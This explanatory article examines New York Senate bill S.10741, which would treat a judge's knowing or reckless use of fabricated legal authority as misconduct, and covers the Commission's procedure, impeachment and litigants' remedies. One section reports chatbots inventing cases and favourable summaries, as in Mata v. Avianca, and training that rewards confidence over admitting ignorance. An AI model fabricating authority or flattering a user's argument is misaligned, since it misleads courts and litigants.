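# New York Senate bill S.10741 on judges who use fabricated legal authority

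## What is bill S.10741, and where does it stand?

S.10741 is a New York State Senate bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use invented law in a ruling. Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it on November 16, 2026, months after the Legislature's regular session for the year ended. It has not become law.

Legal authority is any source that a court relies on to say what the law is, such as a statute, a court rule or an earlier decision. Under the bill, legal authority is "fabricated" if the source does not exist, or if the ruling describes a real source in a materially false way. The New York State Commission on Judicial Conduct (the Commission), which investigates and disciplines the state's judges, would handle violations.

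AI prompted the bill, but the bill would not ban judges from using AI. The headline and photo caption of the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) describe a ban, though the article later explains that a judge's use of AI would not by itself be misconduct. As Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026) points out, the rule concerns the law in the ruling, not the software used to produce it. A judge could use AI every day without breaking the rule, provided that the cases in the rulings were real and fairly described.

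Hinchey is a Democrat first elected to the Senate in 2020. Her district covers Columbia and Greene counties, northern Dutchess and parts of Ulster, in the Hudson Valley and the Catskills. According to the New York State Senate's *About Michelle Hinchey*, 117 of her bills have become law, and she chairs the Agriculture Committee. That committee does not oversee the courts, so she will need colleagues elsewhere in the Senate to advance this bill.

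In her written justification for the bill, which the Post Journal quotes, she writes that New York "should not wait for comparable judicial failures to cause harm". Her argument rests on failures in other courts. In 2025, for instance, two federal judges turned out to have approved inaccurate orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Her wording suggests that she had no New York ruling to point to. The lack of a local example is no reason to dismiss the bill, because an invented case in a ruling can go unnoticed for a long time.

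She also writes that the bill would do this while "preserving lawful and responsible uses of AI". Some judges see considerable value in such uses. Judge Gerald Lebovits, for example, opens *AI and the Courts* (2026), an article for New York judges and litigators, by comparing generative AI to online legal research a few decades ago, as a technology that critics attack but that could transform legal work.

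In a press statement quoted in the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026), Hinchey said judges' decisions affect people's freedom and rights, so their work should rest "on real case law and facts, not AI fabrications". She also said the bill was the first in the country that would hold judges accountable "when their reliance on AI causes real harm".

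That last phrase describes the bill loosely. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the text, the false authority would have to be material, meaning it could have affected the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights, but nobody would have to prove harm.

### Why a false citation in a ruling matters

American courts decide cases partly by following earlier ones. Once an appeals court has settled what a statute means, the trial courts beneath it have to apply that reading. This is meant to give two tenants with the same dispute the same answer from different judges. A judge therefore cites the decisions behind a ruling in a form that lets anyone look them up.

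The citation "678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)", for example, refers to a case decided in 2023 that begins on page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement, which collects decisions of the federal trial courts. "S.D.N.Y." stands for the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan.

Many people depend on such references being right. The losing side reads them to judge whether an appeal is worth the money, and appeals judges read them to see whether the trial judge applied the law correctly. Lawyers in later disputes quote the ruling, sometimes including its account of an older case they haven't read. If that older case was invented, anyone who looks up the ruling will still find a genuine document with a judge's name on it, and will naturally assume that somebody checked its citations.

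A judge's false citation is worse than a lawyer's because it comes after the checks that might catch a lawyer's. When a lawyer cites a case that does not exist, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for it, and the judge should look too. When the false citation is in the ruling, the injured party can ask the judge to reconsider or can appeal, but must first notice the error and then pay for the motion or appeal.

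Judges often don't write the first drafts of the rulings they sign. A judge's office, known as chambers, includes law clerks, who are usually lawyers, and sometimes law student interns. A clerk typically reads both sides' papers, researches the law and writes a draft, which the judge then edits and signs. In many routine matters, a lawyer for one side also submits a proposed order, which is a complete ruling ready for the judge to sign.

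So a false citation can reach a ruling even when the judge didn't write it. Julien Neals of New Jersey, one of the federal judges from 2025, blamed an intern who had used ChatGPT without permission, the Queens Daily Eagle reported. It matters that the bill covers reckless judges as well as knowing ones, because a judge who signs an unchecked draft rarely knows that a case in it is fake. It is harder to tell whether the judge consciously ignored a serious risk that it might be.

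### How a language model produces a case that does not exist

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far.

Legal citations are dangerously well suited to this process because they all have the same form: two names with a "v." between them, a volume, a series, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many of them will reproduce the form almost perfectly. It will also reproduce famous cases correctly, because they appear often in the training text. An obscure appeals ruling from 1994 might appear only once or twice and have almost no effect on the model.

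A user might ask for a case on a narrow point of law. If the model learned little about any real case on that point, the most likely continuation is still text that looks like a citation. The model fills in plausible party names, a court that hears such disputes and a sensible year. It adds a summary that supports the user's argument, because the user asked for a favourable case. This process never consults a list of decided cases. Training can make the problem worse when it rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance. This kind of output is usually called a hallucination, which means false content that a model presents as fact.

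Some products search a legal database before they answer. That makes wholly invented cases less likely, but the model can still misdescribe a case it found. These errors are harder to catch because the citation leads to a real decision, and only someone who reads it will discover that it does not support the point.

New York's state court system has drafted a rule on lawyers' use of AI that individual judges can adopt, with a warning that AI tools "can generate fabricated information or fictitious citations to authority". The law firm Marshall Dennehey quotes the rule in *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys Faulty Reliance*.

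The best-known example comes from Manhattan. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline in federal court, the plaintiff's lawyer described the case to ChatGPT and asked for supporting authority. Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, retells what followed. The chatbot returned six cases, complete with captions and internal citations, and all six were inventions. The lawyer filed them. When neither the other side nor the court could find the cases, the lawyer filed what purported to be the decisions themselves, and those were inventions too. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 sanction. (The sample citation above is the real one for Castel's opinion.)

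The second filing is the more useful warning for anyone who drafts rulings. The lawyer had gone back to ChatGPT for the text of the decisions, but this couldn't verify the citations because a model can invent an opinion as easily as a citation.

In *Mata* the safeguards worked, since people looked for the cases before the judge relied on them. Courts have continued to receive false authority since then. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that in the year to February 2026, judges in at least 13 New York State cases issued sanctions or warnings over fake citations, quotations or other false information in court papers. Six of the 13 cases involved people representing themselves, not all of whom admitted to using AI. The errors were in filings, not rulings, and the count includes only those that somebody caught. It still shows that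 New York judges and their clerks regularly work from papers that contain invented law.

### The path to becoming law

In mid-November 2026 the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to Bot Mutiny, an unsigned blog that cites the Senate's page for the bill. This is little evidence of how much support the bill has, because the Senate ordinarily sends bills to Rules when they arrive after the regular session. This one arrived very late; Roy (2026), in *Legislature concludes for '26*, was already tallying the year's results on June 5.

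It is unclear whether any other senator has co-sponsored the bill, or whether a member of the Assembly, the Legislature's other house, has filed a matching one. Both houses have to pass the same text. A spokesperson for the Commission told the Queens Daily Eagle that it was reviewing the legislation and had no immediate comment.

Before a New York bill reaches the governor, a committee in each house has to send it to the floor, and each house has to pass it by a majority of all its members. That takes 32 of 63 senators and 76 of 150 Assembly members. The governor can sign or veto the bill, and two thirds of each house can override a veto.

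S.10741 has almost no time to complete those steps. It belongs to the Legislature's 2025–2026 session, and New York bills do not ordinarily carry over to the next session. Unless both houses return and pass it before the end of December, it will lapse, and Hinchey will have to file it again under a new number. She seems to expect this, since she told the Queens Daily Eagle that she would push for passage in the 2027 session. She won re-election in November, so she can reintroduce the bill herself. She could change the wording when she does, so readers may want to compare the new text with the old.

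A refiled bill might well start in the Judiciary Committee, because it would add a section to the state's Judiciary Law. That committee already has another proposal about AI and the courts, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9390*, which deals with evidence that one side alleges was produced by generative AI. The Senate will also have a new majority leader, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote. Lewis and Lisa (2026), in *After unanimous vote to lead state Senate, Mayer unveils leadership team*, reported on December 4 that Senator Shelley Mayer had won the post.

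Most bills never pass both houses. The Senate numbers its bills roughly in the order of filing, so the number 10,741 implies that senators had filed more than ten thousand others since January 2025. Only 759 bills from either house passed both in 2026, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a release from a public interest group that lobbies in Albany. On November 4, five months after the session ended, 388 of those bills were still waiting for the governor's decision. If 2027 runs the same way, a bill that passed in June could still be unsigned in November.

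## What would the bill forbid, and what would it allow?

The bill would add a section to the Judiciary Law, the statute that governs New York's courts. According to the Post Journal, a judge would commit misconduct by knowingly or recklessly including, relying on or adopting fabricated legal authority in an adjudicative writing, the bill's term for an official document in which a judge decides something. A complaint would have to satisfy every part of this description, which narrows the rule.

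The wording here comes from paraphrases of the bill in the Post Journal and the Queens Daily Eagle. The fuller definitions of "fabricated" and "material" come from a blog's summary and appear in neither newspaper. Small differences in the official text could change some of the answers below.

### The parts of the rule

The Commission would enforce the rule, and its authority covers judges throughout the state court system, from the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, to the part-time justices of town and village courts, many of whom are not lawyers. It does not cover federal judges, even those who sit in New York, or the administrative law judges who decide disputes inside government agencies. The rule also would not apply to a clerk who wrote a bad draft or a lawyer who submitted a bad proposed order, though their employers and the courts can discipline them in other ways.

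It is less clear how the bill would apply to appeals, because several judges decide them together. One judge usually writes the opinion and the others join it. Joining an opinion arguably means adopting the authorities it cites, but a judge who joins may have read it much less closely than the judge who wrote it.

In describing the documents covered, the Post Journal refers to court opinions and the Queens Daily Eagle refers to court orders. The ordinary meaning of "adjudicative writing" includes both, regardless of length. A speech or a law review article would not count. Rulings that a judge announces aloud in the courtroom are harder to classify, because the court reporter's transcript is a written record but the judge did not write it. If the judge later signs the transcript so that it becomes an official order, it fits the term much more easily.

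The Queens Daily Eagle describes fabricated authority as statutes or case law "that don't actually exist". The wider definition also covers real sources that a ruling describes in a materially false way. The difference matters most for made-up quotations, because they are often attributed to real cases.

Under either definition, the rule covers invented law but not invented facts. In her press statement, Hinchey called for real facts as well as real case law, which goes further than her bill. The Queens Daily Eagle reports that Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants and contained allegations that were not in the original complaint. It adds that New York judges in similar situations could face discipline under the bill. But a New York judge who made only those errors would not have used fabricated legal authority,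 because the errors concern the parties and their dispute.

The three prohibited acts overlap. A judge includes a fake case by citing it in the ruling, and relies on it by using it to reach the result. "Adopting" seems to cover text that somebody else wrote. For example, a judge might write only that a motion is granted for the reasons in the defendant's brief, when the brief relies on an invented case. The judge would then have adopted reasoning that depends on a fake case without citing any case in the order.

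A judge might also read an invented case in a brief, find it persuasive and rule without mentioning it. That is reliance in the everyday sense, though in practice nobody would find out. The bill would probably not cover this if the false authority has to form part of the judge's writing, as the Post Journal's account suggests.

The authority must also be material. Suppose a ruling cites five real decisions for the undisputed point that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and then a sixth that does not exist. Deleting the fake would change nothing, so the judge could argue that it was immaterial. That argument would fail if the fake were the only support for a disputed point. A fake that affected the legal analysis would be material even if the right side won.

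The bill would apply only to judges who act knowingly or recklessly. A judge acts knowingly by citing a case while aware that it is fake. Few judges are likely to do that, so nearly every serious complaint would depend on whether the judge was reckless, which ordinarily means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A judge who signed a decision without noticing the risk would be careless, and carelessness alone would not be misconduct under the bill, even if someone lost the case because of it.

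### The exceptions

According to the Post Journal, misconduct under the bill would not include the mere use of AI, errors that come solely from a good-faith interpretation, immaterial typographical or clerical errors, or other immaterial errors that "can be corrected quickly without adverse ...".

The exceptions for immaterial errors add little, because the rule already requires the false authority to be material. They do give a judge a plain answer to a complaint about a typing mistake. The condition about adverse consequences is harder to interpret. If a litigant paid a lawyer to point out a trivial error, the cost might count as an adverse consequence, but the error would still fall outside the main rule because it is immaterial.

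The bill has no general exception for a judge who corrects a material error. If a judge recklessly signs a ruling that depends on a fake case, learns of the problem that evening and withdraws the ruling the next morning, the judge would still have broken the rule. Prompt correction is only one of the factors the Commission would weigh in deciding how to respond.

The exception for good-faith interpretation matters because judges disagree about what earlier cases mean, and appeals courts exist partly to settle those disagreements. Without the exception, a losing party who disagreed with a judge's reasoning could accuse the judge of misconduct. Judges might then avoid readings they believed were right but expected someone to attack.

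The exception for AI use follows the approach a federal judge took to lawyers three years earlier. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Castel (2023) wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about getting help from a reliable AI tool. Under Hinchey's bill, a judge could have a chatbot summarise the briefs, suggest the result and write every word of the ruling without telling the parties. None of that would in itself break the bill's rule, though other rules might well forbid some of it.

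### Why "AI ban" is the wrong description

Besides its misleading headline and photo caption, the Post Journal article wrongly states that Hinchey wants to make "knowledgeable use or reckless use of AI by judges" professional misconduct. Under the bill, the misconduct would be the knowing or reckless use of fabricated authority, not of AI.

The Queens Daily Eagle is more accurate. It opens by mentioning judges who "recklessly use the technology", but soon explains that the bill does not forbid judges from using AI.

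Suppose a judge pastes a chatbot's draft into a ruling without checking it, and by luck every case in it is real and fairly described. That is a reckless way to use AI, but it would not break the bill's rule. A judge who has never used a chatbot would break the rule by knowingly citing a case that a clerk made up. A ban on AI would forbid what the first judge did and allow what the second did.

The bill's official title also supports the narrower reading because it doesn't mention AI. The New York State Senate lists it as "Prohibits judges from using fabricated legal authority in adjudicative writings". The same list includes a bill that Hinchey introduced in May on "the use of artificial intelligence for utilization review", so her bills do mention AI when it is their subject.

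The rule would cover legal authority that people invent without AI, because neither newspaper's account limits the prohibited conduct to authority produced by a computer. Lawyers and clerks could invent or garble citations long before chatbots existed, and a litigant who loses because of a fake case is harmed just as much if a person made it up. The broad wording would also make the rule easier to enforce, because investigators would not have to prove which program, if any, produced a citation.

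### Five invented rulings

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord to recover a $4,000 deposit, and the judge rules for the landlord. The following hypothetical versions of the ruling each have a different flaw.

In the first example, the judge asks a chatbot to write the ruling and signs it without looking up any of the citations. The tenant loses because she asked for the deposit more than 30 days after moving out, a deadline based on a 1998 appeals decision that does not exist.

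This is the clearest violation of the five. The case is fake, it appears in the ruling, and the landlord won because of it. The judge could only argue about state of mind, and that argument would be weak because a judge who checked nothing would struggle to deny knowing about the risk. The state court system's October 2025 policy on AI lists inaccurate or fabricated information among the technology's dangers, according to an article by the law firm Joseph Hollander. Court employees must also complete a training course before they use AI tools, the Queens Daily Eagle reports.

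In April 2026 a federal judge in New York fined a lawyer $1,500 and ordered further legal education for a similar failure, as Mealey's reported in *Lawyer Hit With $1,500 Sanction Over Fabricated Cites* (2026). The judge found that the lawyer's failure to make sure that a brief contained no fabricated cases was bad faith. Lawyers answer to different rules, so this is only a rough guide to how the Commission would treat a judge. A judge who had looked up every citation but missed one fake would also have a much better defence, because they would have made a real attempt to deal with the risk.

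Suppose the landlord's lawyer wrote the same ruling as a proposed order, and the judge signed it unchanged. "Adopting" describes this almost perfectly, and the invented case is just as material. But the judge may not have known that anyone had used AI. The California judge Bernard Barmann writes in *Don't sign blind* (2026) that trial courts assumed for decades that the authorities lawyers cited were real. He argues that generative AI has destroyed that assumption, and that judges now share the responsibility for checking.

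Even if New York judges have such a duty, failing to perform it could be mere carelessness. Whether it was reckless would probably depend on the surrounding facts. If the tenant's lawyer wrote to the court that the 1998 case could not be found, and the judge read the letter and signed the order anyway, that looks reckless. If the lawyer who drafted the order had a good reputation and the other side raised no objection, it probably doesn't. A tenant without a lawyer may not know how to look for the case, so her silence should reassure the judge less than a lawyer's would, but it is not in itself a warning sign.

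A false quotation is harder to classify. This time the ruling quotes a real decision as allowing a landlord to keep a deposit "for any breach of the lease". Those words appear nowhere in the decision, which allows this only for unpaid rent and damage. The judge could reply that the case exists, which would be a defense on the Queens Daily Eagle's narrow description, but on the wider definition the quotation materially misdescribes a real source, and the judge has broken the rule if the error was reckless.

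The wider definition makes more sense, because a made-up quotation from a real decision can defeat the tenant just as easily as an invented case. Schlegel's *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* mentions a federal judge who withdrew an opinion after a lawyer flagged made-up quotations and authorities. If the made-up quotation accurately summed up the real decision, however, the error might be immaterial, because the tenant would have lost under that decision too.

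The bill would not punish a judge for getting a page number wrong. If a ruling cites a real decision and describes it correctly, but gives page 434 instead of page 443, that is an immaterial clerical error because anyone can still find the decision by its name.

A small slip can still be material. If a ruling attributed a trial court's decision to the Court of Appeals, readers would think that every other court in the state had to follow it, which could change the result. But a typing slip of this kind would rarely be reckless, so it usually wouldn't violate the bill even if it was material.

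In the last version, the judge relies on a real decision about shops and offices and concludes that it applies to homes too. The tenant's lawyer and most specialists think this is plainly wrong. The good-faith exception covers this judge, and the tenant's remedy is an appeal. It would be different if the ruling stated that the earlier case was about a home, because that would be a false statement about the case even if the judge called it an interpretation. The distinction will not always be so clear, because lawyers often argue about what a decision "held", meaning the point of law it settled.

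### When the judge trusted a clerk

Many judges would say in their defense that they trusted the person who wrote the draft. Whether that defense would work depends on what "recklessly" means, and neither newspaper reports a definition from the bill.

New York law defines recklessness in more than one way. Under the Penal Law, which defines crimes, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it, in a way that departs grossly from how a reasonable person would act. In *Saarinen v. Kerr* (1994), a civil case about a police chase, the Court of Appeals described recklessness as disregarding a "known or obvious" risk that made harm highly probable, with conscious indifference to the outcome. The word "obvious" makes it harder for a judge to avoid a finding of recklessness by claiming never to have thought about the risk. But "highly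 probable" is a demanding standard, since a single unchecked draft may be more likely than not to contain only real cases.

A judge might ban AI in chambers, but a clerk who has worked for that judge for ten years without a serious mistake might secretly use a chatbot for the deposit case. Suppose the judge reads the draft for its reasoning and signs it, knowing in a general way that chatbots invent cases but not that this draft might contain one. Under either model, this judge was probably careless at most.

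The answer changes if the judge knows that the clerk uses ChatGPT to save time, and if the judge caught a fake case in one of the clerk's drafts last month. In this version, the new draft depends on a decision that the judge has never heard of, despite handling deposit disputes for years, and could look up in two minutes. A judge who signs the draft without checking has ignored a specific warning, and trust in the clerk is no longer a convincing excuse.

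Most real complaints would probably fall between these two. A judge might suspect that the clerks use AI but never have asked. If recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, the judge could benefit from not asking, which is a bad incentive in a law meant to encourage checking. The Commission could infer awareness from the judge's training and earlier incidents, but it would still have to reconstruct what the judge was thinking when signing the document.

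If the bill leaves "recklessly" undefined, Hinchey could define it when she files the bill again. She could, for instance, specify that a judge is reckless to sign a ruling when nobody in chambers has looked up the cases it depends on. Judges would then know exactly what they had to do, but the rule would also cover some who were only overworked or careless, whom the present wording appears to exclude.

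## What would happen to the judge, and to the ruling?

A judge who broke the rule in S.10741 would face the same process and penalties as for any other misconduct. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission would punish violations under the powers the constitution already gives it. The bill would add a list of factors for the Commission to weigh and let it send a finding to the Assembly, which can impeach judges. The bill would not change the ruling, so a party who lost because of an invented case would still have to go back to court.

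### Who sits on the Commission

Article VI, section 22 of the state constitution creates the Commission and gives it eleven members (New York State Senate, *Commission on judicial conduct; membership; organization and procedure*, 2014). The governor appoints four: a judge, a lawyer who is not a judge, and two people who are neither. The chief judge, who heads the Court of Appeals, appoints three judges from lower courts. The Senate's majority and minority leaders and the Assembly's speaker and minority leader each appoint one member, who may not be a judge or retired judge.

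Judges hold four of the eleven seats on the State Commission on Judicial Conduct. Disciplining a judge takes six votes, so the four judges cannot block it by themselves when every member attends. The Commission's administrator told legislators that no single official appoints a majority of the members (Tembeckjian, 2026, *Statement of Robert H. Tembeckjian*). Members serve four-year terms without pay. The Legislature sets the Commission's budget, so its funding does not depend on the court system it polices. In 2024–25 it had 22 lawyers and nine investigators.

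### From complaint to penalty

Article 2-A of the Judiciary Law, reproduced in the New York State Commission on Judicial Conduct's *Judiciary Law Article 2-A. State Commission on Judicial Conduct*, sets out the procedure. If the tenant who lost her $4,000 deposit discovers that the 1998 decision cited in the ruling does not exist, she can send the Commission a signed, written complaint. If nobody complains but a newspaper reports the mistake, the Commission can open a case itself, on a complaint that its administrator signs. It can dismiss a complaint that plainly lacks merit, or investigate.

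Staff may begin with a preliminary inquiry, interviewing the lawyers and reviewing the court file and transcripts, as Powelson (2026) explains in *Complaints against NY judges hit all-time high*. An invented case makes this stage unusually easy, since anyone with a legal database can confirm in a few minutes that the case isn't there. Finding out what the judge knew is much harder. The Commission can subpoena witnesses and documents, in principle including the clerk, earlier drafts and any surviving chatbot records, but a judge might well argue that discussions in chambers are confidential.

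If the evidence justifies a hearing, the administrator signs formal charges and the judge has 20 days to answer them. The Commission can appoint a referee, an outside lawyer who hears the evidence and reports back. The judge can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine. The hearing is private unless the judge asks in writing for a public one. The judge and the administrator can also agree on the facts and skip the hearing, if the Commission approves, which might suit a judge whose mistake is already in the public record.

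At least eight Commission members must take part in the decision. They can issue a public reprimand, either an admonition or the more serious censure, or they can decide on removal. A judge who is admonished or censured loses no pay and no time on the bench. The Commission cannot impose a fine or suspend a judge as a punishment, so it has no penalty between a public reprimand and removal. For lesser lapses, it sends a confidential letter of caution.

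The public usually knows nothing about the case until the decision, because the Commission's files are confidential. The Commission's findings become public only after the judge has received a copy through the chief judge. The judge then has 30 days to ask the Court of Appeals for a review. That court can increase the penalty as well as reduce or cancel it. It reviewed no disciplinary decisions in 2025, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Annual Report of the Clerk of the Court* (2026). If the judge doesn't ask for a review, an admonition or censure takes effect, and the Court of Appeals orders any removal. A removed judge cannot hold judicial office in New York again.

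Some judges resign before they can be removed. The Commission can still seek removal, which would bar the judge from returning to the bench, if it sends its decision to the chief judge within 120 days after the court system receives the resignation. A judge can also settle the case by promising never to return. Richard Snyder, a town justice, did this in 2025 after telling the Commission that he knew defendants were guilty because they had gotten a ticket.

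### How often the Commission disciplines judges

The Commission received 3,363 complaints in 2025, a record for the fifth year in a row and about twice as many as five years earlier. Powelson reports that its staff made 582 preliminary inquiries and opened 141 new investigations. Most complaints ended at the first reading, usually because they objected to the result of a case, and the Commission leaves ordinary legal mistakes to the appeals courts. It authorized formal charges against 23 judges.

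Twenty-five judges received public discipline, about one for every 135 complaints. The 2025 figures below come from Abusive Discretion's *NY Judicial Conduct Commission Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the totals since 1978 come from Tembeckjian.

| Public outcome | 2025 | 1978–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 185 |
| Resignation with a promise not to return | 15 | 159 |
| Censure | 7 | 359 |
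| Admonition | 3 | 291 |
| Total | 25 | 994 |

Another 31 judges received confidential letters in 2025, and 13 resigned during investigations without promising to stay off the bench. The Commission will resume those investigations if the judges try to return.

Recent cases give a rough sense of how severely the Commission punishes misconduct. It censured Donald Hull, a town justice with 46 years on the bench and no earlier discipline, over an eviction hearing in which he let a fellow justice interject and made a remark about "Mexicans" to tenants of Mexican heritage. It admonished a Brooklyn judge for repeatedly mentioning her position while contesting fines for litter outside her home, according to Law360's *NY Judge Admonished For Using Title To Fight Garbage Fines*. In August 2026 it declined to discipline Chief Judge Rowan Wilson for remarks attacking sentencing laws. Newsday's *Chief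 judge gets his ethics reviewed* (2026) reports that the Commission essentially accepted his defense that he had chosen his words poorly.

None of these cases was about legal research, so they can't settle how a judge would be disciplined for a fake citation. Still, a first offense seems much more likely to end in a letter or a reprimand than in removal. The judge could make things worse by refusing to cooperate with the investigation, since the Commission treats refusal as separate misconduct.

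### What the bill's list of factors would change

The Post Journal reports that the bill would require the Commission to consider how many fabricated authorities the ruling contained, how material they were, and whether they affected the outcome. The Commission would also have to consider which verification procedures applied, what training the judge had received, and whether the judge repeated the error or promptly corrected it.

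The Commission could already weigh these factors. The list would stop it from overlooking any of them, and judges would know in advance what would count. But the list seems to give the factors no weights. A judge might cite one fake case, decide a tenant's claim based on it, and withdraw the ruling the next morning. Citing only one fake case and correcting the ruling quickly would help the judge, but the effect on the outcome would not. The Commission would have to decide which mattered more, which is presumably what the Queens Daily Eagle means when it reports that the Commission would set the punishment case by case.

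Training could count for or against a judge. A judge who has taken the court system's AI course has less excuse for not knowing that chatbots invent cases, but could also point to the course as proof of taking the risk seriously. Verification is easier to assess. A judge who gave clerks standing instructions to look up every citation, and made sure they did, has a much better case than one who never raised the subject.

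An earlier incident could also count against a judge twice. If a judge signs a second ruling that cites a fake case a month after the first, the first incident helps to prove recklessness because it served as a warning. The Commission would then count it again as repetition when choosing the penalty. This may be fair, since repeat offenders usually get heavier penalties, but a judge's lawyer would certainly object.

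### Impeachment by the Legislature

According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission could also send a finding of misconduct to the Assembly for possible impeachment. Article 2-A already directs the Commission to refer matters to officials, including the governor, the chief judge and prosecutors, when the action needed is within their powers, but it does not list the Assembly. Adding the Assembly would change little in practice, because it can impeach a judge without a referral and the Commission's findings are normally public by the time they are final. A referral would mainly put pressure on the Assembly to respond.

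Impeachment is a formal accusation, followed by a trial. The New York State Senate's *Court for the trial of impeachments* (2014), another section of the constitution's judiciary article, sets out the procedure. A majority of all Assembly members, or 76, must vote to impeach. Once the charges reach the Senate, the judge cannot hear cases unless acquitted. The lieutenant governor, the senators and the judges of the Court of Appeals sit as the trial court, and two thirds of those present must agree to convict. If all 71 are present, conviction requires 48 votes.

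The court can remove the judge and can also ban them from holding any public office in the state. The ban is the only way impeachment is harsher than the Commission's process, where removal bars a judge only from judicial office. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges afterwards.

New York has rarely impeached and removed a judge. The best-known case dates from 1872, when the impeachment court removed George Barnard, a judge who had served the corrupt political machine of William "Boss" Tweed. A judge today could probably avoid a trial by resigning. The New York State Assembly's *Memorandum of Law* (2021) concluded that the Legislature probably could not impeach and convict someone who had left office, though it called the question unsettled.

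The Legislature can also remove judges without impeaching them. The New York State Senate's *Removal of certain judges and justices, by legislature* allows two thirds of each house to remove a judge of the Court of Appeals or a justice of the Supreme Court, which in New York is the main trial court. Two thirds of the Senate can remove judges of several other courts if the governor recommends it. Both routes require a stated cause and a chance for the judge to answer it. The Queens Daily Eagle is therefore not quite right to call the Commission the only authority in the state that can remove a judge.

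It seems unlikely that 76 Assembly members would vote to impeach a judge over a fabricated citation, unless the judge had invented it deliberately or kept using fabricated citations after a warning.

### Can the Legislature decide what counts as misconduct?

The constitution lets the Commission discipline judges and gives the Court of Appeals final authority over that discipline. It allows discipline "for cause, including, but not limited to, misconduct in office", persistent failure to perform judicial duties, habitual intemperance, and conduct that harms the administration of justice. It does not define misconduct.

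Supporters of the bill can rely on that open-ended wording. If the list of causes is not complete, a statute that names another takes no power from the Commission. Knowingly citing a fake case would surely be misconduct in office anyway. The Legislature has also long regulated judges. The Judiciary Law, for example, forbids them to hear a close relative's case. And the bill would leave the penalty to the Commission and the Court of Appeals, which could still impose none.

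The argument against the bill is that the constitution lets the Legislature decide how the Commission operates, but not what standard of conduct judges must meet. Section 22 leaves the Commission's "organization and procedure" and its handling of complaints to ordinary statutes, but does not mention the standard of conduct. Under Section 20 of the same article, the court system's chief administrator issues rules of conduct for judges, with the approval of the Court of Appeals. The Commission has also built up precedent through its own decisions, as the lawyer Richard Emery notes in *Demystifying the Operations of the Commission on Judicial Conduct*. If legislators can add an offense whenever they are unhappy with the courts, they might use that power against judges whose rulings they dislike.

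*NYS Senate Deputy Leader Gianaris & Judiciary Chair Hoylman-Sigal Introduce Bills* (Hoylman-Sigal, 2023) describes a 2023 bill to stop judges from escaping investigation by resigning, and to let the Commission make an investigation public once it had filed formal charges. The constitution plainly leaves such procedural changes to the Legislature. S.10741 would go further by defining an offense, which the Legislature has less clear authority to do.

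The supporters seem to have the better argument on the prohibition itself, because it mostly names conduct that the Commission could already punish. The exceptions look more vulnerable. An ordinary statute cannot take away a power that the constitution grants, and a list of things that are "not misconduct" might do that. Suppose the Commission concluded that a judge whose rulings were full of small citation errors had persistently failed to do the job. The judge would point to the exception for immaterial errors, and the Commission would reply that the constitution overrides it. If the bill does not already limit its exceptions to the new section, Hinchey could remove most of this problem by adding that limit when she refiles the bill.

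The Court of Appeals would probably settle the question when a disciplined judge asked for review. Its members would be ruling on a statute that also applied to them. A judge who won the argument might still be punished, since the Commission could bring the same charge under the existing rules of conduct. In late November the Commission was still reviewing the bill and had not taken a position.

### What the losing party can do

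Disciplining the judge won't get the tenant's $4,000 back. Bot Mutiny points out that the bill would not automatically reverse a ruling, and the Commission has no authority to change one. The tenant may also lose her chance to appeal if she waits for the judge to be disciplined. Hull was censured more than two years after the October 2022 eviction hearing, while the usual deadline for an appeal in a civil case is 30 days after one side serves the other with the order and notice of its entry in the court's records.

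If the ruling decided a motion, her cheapest option is often a motion to reargue, which asks the same judge to reconsider because the judge overlooked or misunderstood something. Relying on an invented case fits that description very well. The motion is normally due within the same 30 days. After a trial without a jury, she would instead ask the judge to set the decision aside, usually within 15 days. Either way, she is asking a judge to admit an embarrassing mistake, though some will be glad to fix it before an appeals court sees it.

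A motion to reargue does not extend the deadline for an appeal, and a party cannot appeal a refusal to allow reargument, so a careful lawyer would also file a notice of appeal. Mondaq's *2025 annual report of clerk of the court of appeals* reports that no motion to reargue has succeeded at the Court of Appeals since 2012. Trial judges do sometimes grant them, and a ruling's reliance on a nonexistent precedent seems as strong a ground as any.

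If the tenant discovers the fake case months later, she can ask the court to vacate, or cancel, its judgment. New York's civil procedure statute allows this for certain reasons, including new evidence and fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct by the opposing party. She has a strong argument for misconduct if the landlord's lawyer put the fake case in a proposed order. If the judge's clerk got it from a chatbot, none of the statute's reasons fits well, because legal error is not among them. She would then have to rely on the court's general power to vacate a judgment in the interests of justice, which the Court of Appeals recognized in *Woodson v. Mendon Leasing Corp.* (2003) and which judges use sparingly. Her chances could therefore depend on who introduced the fake case, even though the harm to her is the same.

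An appeal puts the case in front of different judges, often in the Appellate Division, the level below the Court of Appeals. They can decide the legal question anew and would give the invented decision no weight. But they would also ask whether the result was right. If a real statute or decision set the same 30-day deadline, the tenant would lose again. If nothing did, the judges could reverse the ruling or send the case back, possibly to a different judge, as the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit has done.

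A claim for $4,000 may well have started in small claims court, where the loser can win an appeal only by showing that the result failed to do "substantial justice" under the law. A ruling based on a deadline that no court or legislature set ought to meet that test, but a lawyer could easily charge more than the deposit to argue it.

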